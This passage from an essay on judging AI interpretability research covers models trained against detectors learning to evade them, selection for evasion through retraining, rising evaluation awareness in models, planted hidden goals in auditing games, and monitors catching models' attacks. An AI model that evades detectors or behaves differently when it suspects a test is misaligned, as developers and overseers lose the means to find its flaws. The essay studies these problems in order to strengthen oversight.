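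Published experiments have found both outcomes, depending largely on how strongly training pushes against the detector and whether an honest way of doing the task is easy to learn. Methods also differ in how much they reward a model for looking good to the detector. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes an unwanted concept while the model learns, gives no such reward. Using a tool to find faulty training examples, as Anthropic did with the language-switching fault in Opus 4.6, puts even less pressure on the tool.

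Training a model against a detector can lead a developer to release more flawed models than using the detector only as a test, even if the training usually corrects the flaw. Imagine 100 models with the same flaw and a detector that catches 90 of them. A developer who uses it only as a test holds back 90 and releases 10 flawed models. Another developer trains each model until the detector no longer flags it, which corrects 70 models and teaches the other 30 to pass. All 100 now look safe, so this developer releases 30 flawed models. Training on the detector is better only if it corrects more than 90 of the 100, or if the first developer would have released the flagged models anyway. A second detector that is kept out of training would help both developers. If it caught 60% of the flawed models that the first one missed, the first developer would release 4 flawed models and the second would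 release 12.

Keeping a detector out of the reward doesn't fully prevent selection for models that evade it. A developer who retrains a model whenever the detector flags it, and releases the first version that passes, is also selecting for evasion. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a flawed model that passes, 20 attempts have a 33% chance of producing at least one. Developers who look for the cause of each failure before retraining need fewer attempts.

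### Who has the tools, and what they use them for first

The companies that train the strongest models also have the best access to their internals, so insights gained there reach the people building the next model first. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how much this affects what interpretability teams study. One suspected that Anthropic's team feels pressure to work on what excites its colleagues, while another thought the team chose its research almost freely. Neither had direct evidence. An outside assessor would be less exposed to such pressure and, with detectors the developer has never seen, could still test a model trained against the developer's own tools.

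Hobbhahn and Chan suggested circulating the riskier findings among a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered detection methods such as probes fairly safe to publish and fundamental insights riskier. By that measure, the research Ngo and Gao most want needs the most care. Secrecy can also slow progress on tools, which improve when many people use them and report their faults. One writer, quoted in the comments, would accept AI progress arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models easily. That might be a good trade if five years remained, but a bad one if only one did. Future models may also be trained on a published detector's description, so some detectors are worth keeping private even if the science behind them is public.

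It also matters whether a finding is used first to improve capabilities or to improve safety. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) urges researchers to say which decisions their work would change, because people often think the field has little practical impact. The advice is sensible, but a team under pressure to show results can demonstrate a higher benchmark score much more easily than a harm that didn't happen. Astra's ability to read weights has followed this pattern so far. In the first reports, it helped raise a small model's mathematics score sixfold, but in the Turing Institute's audits it never found a hidden trigger.

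## How to judge interpretability work by its link to safety

People can check the steps by which a piece of interpretability research would prevent harm, even though nobody can count the harms it prevents. A finding about a network's internals reduces harm only if six conditions hold, and each needs its own evidence.

### The chain from a finding to less harm

| Link | Evidence that would establish it | Weaker evidence that people often accept |
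|---|---|---|
| The claim about the internals is true | Changing the feature has the predicted effect, and the same analysis of a randomised network finds nothing similar | Clear examples that the researchers picked |
| It holds on the models that matter | The same result on a current commercial model, or on several models of increasing size | A result on one small model |
| It lets someone predict or change behaviour | Predictions that the researchers wrote down before the experiment, or an intervention that works on new inputs without side effects | An explanation of behaviour they had already seen |
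| It beats the baseline | A comparison in which the simplest alternative got as much time and care | A comparison with an older interpretability method |
| Someone decides differently because of it | A developer who said beforehand which result would change the decision, and then changed it | A paragraph in a model's safety document |
| The decision reduces harm | Fewer incidents, or past incidents that the change would have stopped | The decision itself |

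To use the chain, a reviewer estimates how likely each link is to hold if the earlier ones do, and multiplies the results. Suppose a team working on a new audit method estimates 90%, 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 50%. The product is about 3%. Even if more experiments made the team certain of its claim about the internals, the product would rise only to 3.6%. The weakest link is the 20% chance that anyone decides differently. If the team asked the people who approve releases what result would change their minds, and redesigned the method so that it could produce such a result, that chance might rise to 40% and the product to 6.5%.

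A method can work even if the claim behind it is false. For example, a probe might detect harmful requests by their punctuation and work well until someone punctuates them differently. Developers who rely on such a method don't know when to stop trusting it, so a method that skips the first link deserves some credit, but less than one that establishes it.

The last link is the hardest to establish. As Rohin Shah argued about audits, holding back a dangerous model may achieve little if a less careful company releases a similar one. Replaying old incidents probably gives the best available evidence. Anthropic did this when it ran new monitors on transcripts of its models' attacks and counted the attacks they caught.

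### What the rival standards measure

Most researchers judge their work by one standard, which covers only part of the chain.

A reconstruction score measures how closely a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a model's activations. Teams can calculate it automatically with little compute, so they can compare many designs quickly. A perfect score would show that the SAE had lost nothing, but imperfect scores are hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it didn't know how much error was acceptable or how to tell from the error what an SAE could do. A good score also doesn't establish that the features are real, since SAEs trained on random networks often score about as well.

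An explanation is less likely to pass a test by accident if it has to predict new behaviour, and researchers can use this test before they have an application in mind. DeepMind's team suggests using the explanation to find the smallest change to a prompt that should alter the model's behaviour, or to build an input that should fool the model if the explanation is right. But predictions also need to be compared with a baseline. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, somebody who always predicts a refusal will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the model's internals. Predictions also test the explanation only on the inputs that researchers try. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and far more possible prompts.

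Downstream tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or finding a planted goal, let researchers compare an explanation with rival methods on problems that people outside the field care about. This standard is also the most likely to give unwelcome results, as DeepMind's team found with SAEs. Apart from the risk that researchers tune a method to the task, the main weakness is that the result depends on which task they choose. SAEs perform poorly at detecting known concepts but better at finding unknown ones. Downstream tasks also favour mature methods, since a new idea may need years of work before it can beat a well-tuned baseline.

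Two position papers from 2026 use the word "actionable" for different standards. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* is about people's decisions, so it covers the link that the other standards leave out. Its weakness is that researchers can name a decision without asking the person who makes it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, want a definition of interpretability that people can test formally and use to design models. They propose four conditions:

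- A particular user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- The model keeps only the information that its task requires.
- The model's variables mean the same as the user's concepts, so that "red" in the model matches "red" for the person.
- The model is of a kind that the user can reason about. For someone who can only reason in straight-line relationships, it has to be linear.

The condition about information makes it practical to check the condition about prediction. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations, too many for a person to check. If its answer depends on only three yes-or-no concepts, the person has eight cases to check. Barbiero and colleagues consider the ability to predict outputs necessary but not sufficient, because a user might predict a model's outputs correctly without understanding how it works inside.

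Their definition is more precise than most, and researchers can use it to identify which condition a model fails. It suits models designed to be readable. A leading language model would probably fail at least two of the conditions for any human user, and the definition helps little in ranking partial explanations of such a model. It also isn't a safety standard. A lending model that rejects everyone from one district could meet all four conditions and still do harm until somebody stopped using it.

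### How often experts agree

Funders could instead ask experienced researchers which project looks better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how reliable such judgments are. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs, and revised them.

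Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other pair of researchers only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments made with strong confidence. For the benchmark itself, they kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. That figure therefore describes unusually clear cases.

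Judges can also agree without being right. If two judges each pick the better proposal with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Judges who are right 62% of the time would agree 53% of the time, and those who are right 87% of the time would agree 77% of the time. Agreement of 53% is therefore compatible with weak but real skill. But judges who share a mistaken belief will also agree, and the labels record only which projects researchers preferred, not which turned out well.

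Recordings of the discussions show why reviewers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. The chain should help with the first two kinds, because reviewers who estimate each link separately can see whether they differ about the baseline or the decision, and look for evidence on that point. Nobody has tested whether it does. *TASTE* offers only indirect support, and its proposals came from other areas of AI safety.

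AI models did worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%, with margins of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, implying that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

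Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so even the lowest score could be due to bad luck.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals with each other while the models had not. The reply conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had such a discussion. Another commenter worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A funder who spent a day on each might do better.

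AI judgment looks much stronger when experiments have scores. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had a fixed coding agent run the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert on each problem with 2.3 times less computing power (with a margin from 1.15 to 4.37). But the models were given the problems, and *TASTE* comes closer to testing the choice of which problem to work on. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, counts auditing games among the tasks that developers can already hand to AI, because anyone can check the score, and expects people to keep deciding which scores are worth raising. Reviewers could divide the chain in the same way, with agents running the comparisons with baselines and people judging whether a better result would matter.

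### Four works on the chain

The table applies the chain to four works from earlier sections.

| Link | SAE with lower reconstruction error | Steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cammarata's neuron audit | Auditing game with a planted goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes for the error, unknown for the features | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Holds on the models that matter | Yes, SAEs work on large models | Yes in 2025, unknown now | Unknown | Unknown |
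| Predicts or changes behaviour | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Beats the baseline | No for known concepts | No direct comparison with better tests | Mixed | Mixed |
| Changes a decision | None known | Yes for later audits, no for the release | None known | None directly |
| Reduces harm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The SAE has the shortest chain of evidence connecting it to safety. Its developers can prove that the error fell, but nobody knows what the improvement lets safety researchers do. The developers could test this by planting flaws in several models and giving one group of auditors the old SAE and another the new one. If the second group found no more flaws than the first, the lower error would be a technical improvement with no known bearing on safety.

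The steering of Sonnet 4.5 comes closest to linking interpretability to safety, mainly because the researchers worked on the model that Anthropic was about to release. The claim about the model's internals is uncertain, since the steering vector may have made the model less cautious as well as less likely to recognize tests. The effect on decisions is also smaller than the example's fame suggests, since Anthropic released the model anyway. To show that such findings affect release decisions, a developer would have to announce before the audit what rate of misbehavior would delay a release.

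It is also unclear whether the result still holds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). thezvi infers that, without a change of course, future versions will always be aware. If a model treats every conversation as a possible test, researchers may struggle to find the contrasting cases that a steering vector needs. They would have to repeat the Sonnet experiment on such a model to find out.

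Cammarata's audit makes the largest claim and has the shortest track record. Its count of neurons with one main meaning depends on the auditor's cutoff, although the later technical paper improved on this with predictions and interventions. Those predictions are about which texts activate a neuron, but safety researchers need to predict what the model will do. Neuron descriptions would help with that only if somebody could combine many of them, a step Nanda and Hilton doubt. A direct test would give one group descriptions of all the active neurons and another group only the model's past answers, then ask both to predict its responses to new prompts. The audit also covered an open-weight model, and nobody has published the same figures for a leading commercial one.

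In the auditing game, the researchers knew the correct answer because they had planted it, which makes that link as strong as it can be but weakens the next one. DeepMind's team leaves deliberately flawed models off its list of useful settings because their oddities may not carry over to real systems, and it asks projects that use them for a more convincing theory of impact. A plain search of the training data, used as a baseline, matched the SAE in one part of the exercise, but AI agents with a tool that translates activations into text later beat agents without it. The exercise did not change any release. It contributed to a real audit indirectly, by helping others build a benchmark for the translation tool that Anthropic then used in auditing Claude Opus 4.6.

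Nobody has established the last link for any of the four, partly because these models have caused limited harm and a safeguard against rare events can work for years without visible effect.

### Research with no route yet

Some research would score close to zero on this chain because nobody can yet say which decision it would affect. If Ngo is right about where breakthroughs come from, rejecting all of it would be a mistake. But funders who supported all of it would have no way to tell research that needs more time from research that will never be useful.

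Reviewers can ask researchers to set a time limit instead of showing a use. DeepMind's allowance of two weeks and one extension suits a question that a few experiments can settle, but a theory of how networks store concepts might need a year. Setting the limit in advance matters more than its length. DeepMind's team recommends reviewing the results at the end with someone outside the project, who has less reason to want them to be good. The team also advises researchers who have confirmed nothing after several explorations to work on a defined task for a while.

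The limit only works if researchers have said beforehand what would count as progress. The median delay before any safety use could be many years, so the milestone has to come sooner. For a project on neuron descriptions, it might be that by June, people who see only the descriptions will be better at predicting which of 100 new prompts the model refuses than people who see 100 of its past answers. This sets a date and a baseline, and the team could clearly fail to meet it. For a theory, the milestone could be a prediction that a rival theory gets wrong. Cammarata came close to this by retraining one image model at many sizes. Superposition suggests that smaller networks should mix more unrelated concepts, but they mostly used broader ones.

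Researchers who can't commit to a milestone can start with a provisional one. DeepMind's team did this when it read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. It set out to find odd behaviour, and then to check whether the model was aware of being in training or a test. It found some awareness, along with signs of frustration, such as the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". The team says the work was much less productive before it had a goal, even one it expected to change.

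### How large a share open-ended research should get

A time limit determines when an open-ended project should end, but a funder must also decide how many of these projects to support. That depends on how much time remains before the important decisions and how often open-ended work leads to a major advance.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of each kind of research grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. Let *a* be the chance that planned research produces a use in time, multiplied by what that use is worth, and let *b* be the same product for open-ended research. The funder should move people between the two until the next person would add as much in either, which happens when the open-ended share is

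*b*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

This example can use the chances from the earlier invented comparison, in which planned research had a 15% chance of ever working and a median delay of two years, and open-ended research had a 40% chance and a median delay of 15 years. It assumes that an ordinary use is worth 1, that a breakthrough on the scale of thermodynamics is worth 20, and that planned research produces only ordinary uses.

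With three years left, planned research has a 9.7% chance of being used in time, so *a* is 0.097. Open-ended research has a 5.2% chance. If one in ten of its successes is a breakthrough worth 20 ordinary successes, the average success is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, so *b* is 0.052 × 2.9, or 0.15. The best share for open-ended research is then *b*² / (*a*² + *b*²) = 0.0225 / (0.0094 + 0.0225), or about 71%.

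| Time available | No breakthroughs | 5% of successes are breakthroughs | 10% are breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, uses arrive at a steady rate | 22% | 52% | 71% |
| 3 years, most delays between 7.5 and 30 years | Under 1% | Under 1% | About 1% |
| 14 years, uses arrive at a steady rate | 62% | 86% | 93% |

With 14 years left, most of the money should go to open-ended research under any of these assumptions about breakthroughs. With three years left, the split depends almost entirely on whether a few uses arrive early. A funder who thinks the two three-year rows are equally likely, and expects one success in ten to be a breakthrough, should average the chances of a use in time (5.2% and 0.4%) before applying the formula, which gives open-ended research a share of about 41%.

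These shares apply to the whole field, so a funder has to look at what others already support. If 41% of researchers should do open-ended work and 60% already do, the next grant should go to a planned project. Since Anthropic and DeepMind changed direction, too few researchers may now be doing open-ended work, but nobody has counted.

Funders could replace the most important guess in this calculation with data. They would list interpretability findings as researchers publish them, including those that look useless, and record when, if ever, a developer first uses each one in a decision about a model. After a few years, the list would show whether early uses are common or rare, without the bias of starting from the successes.
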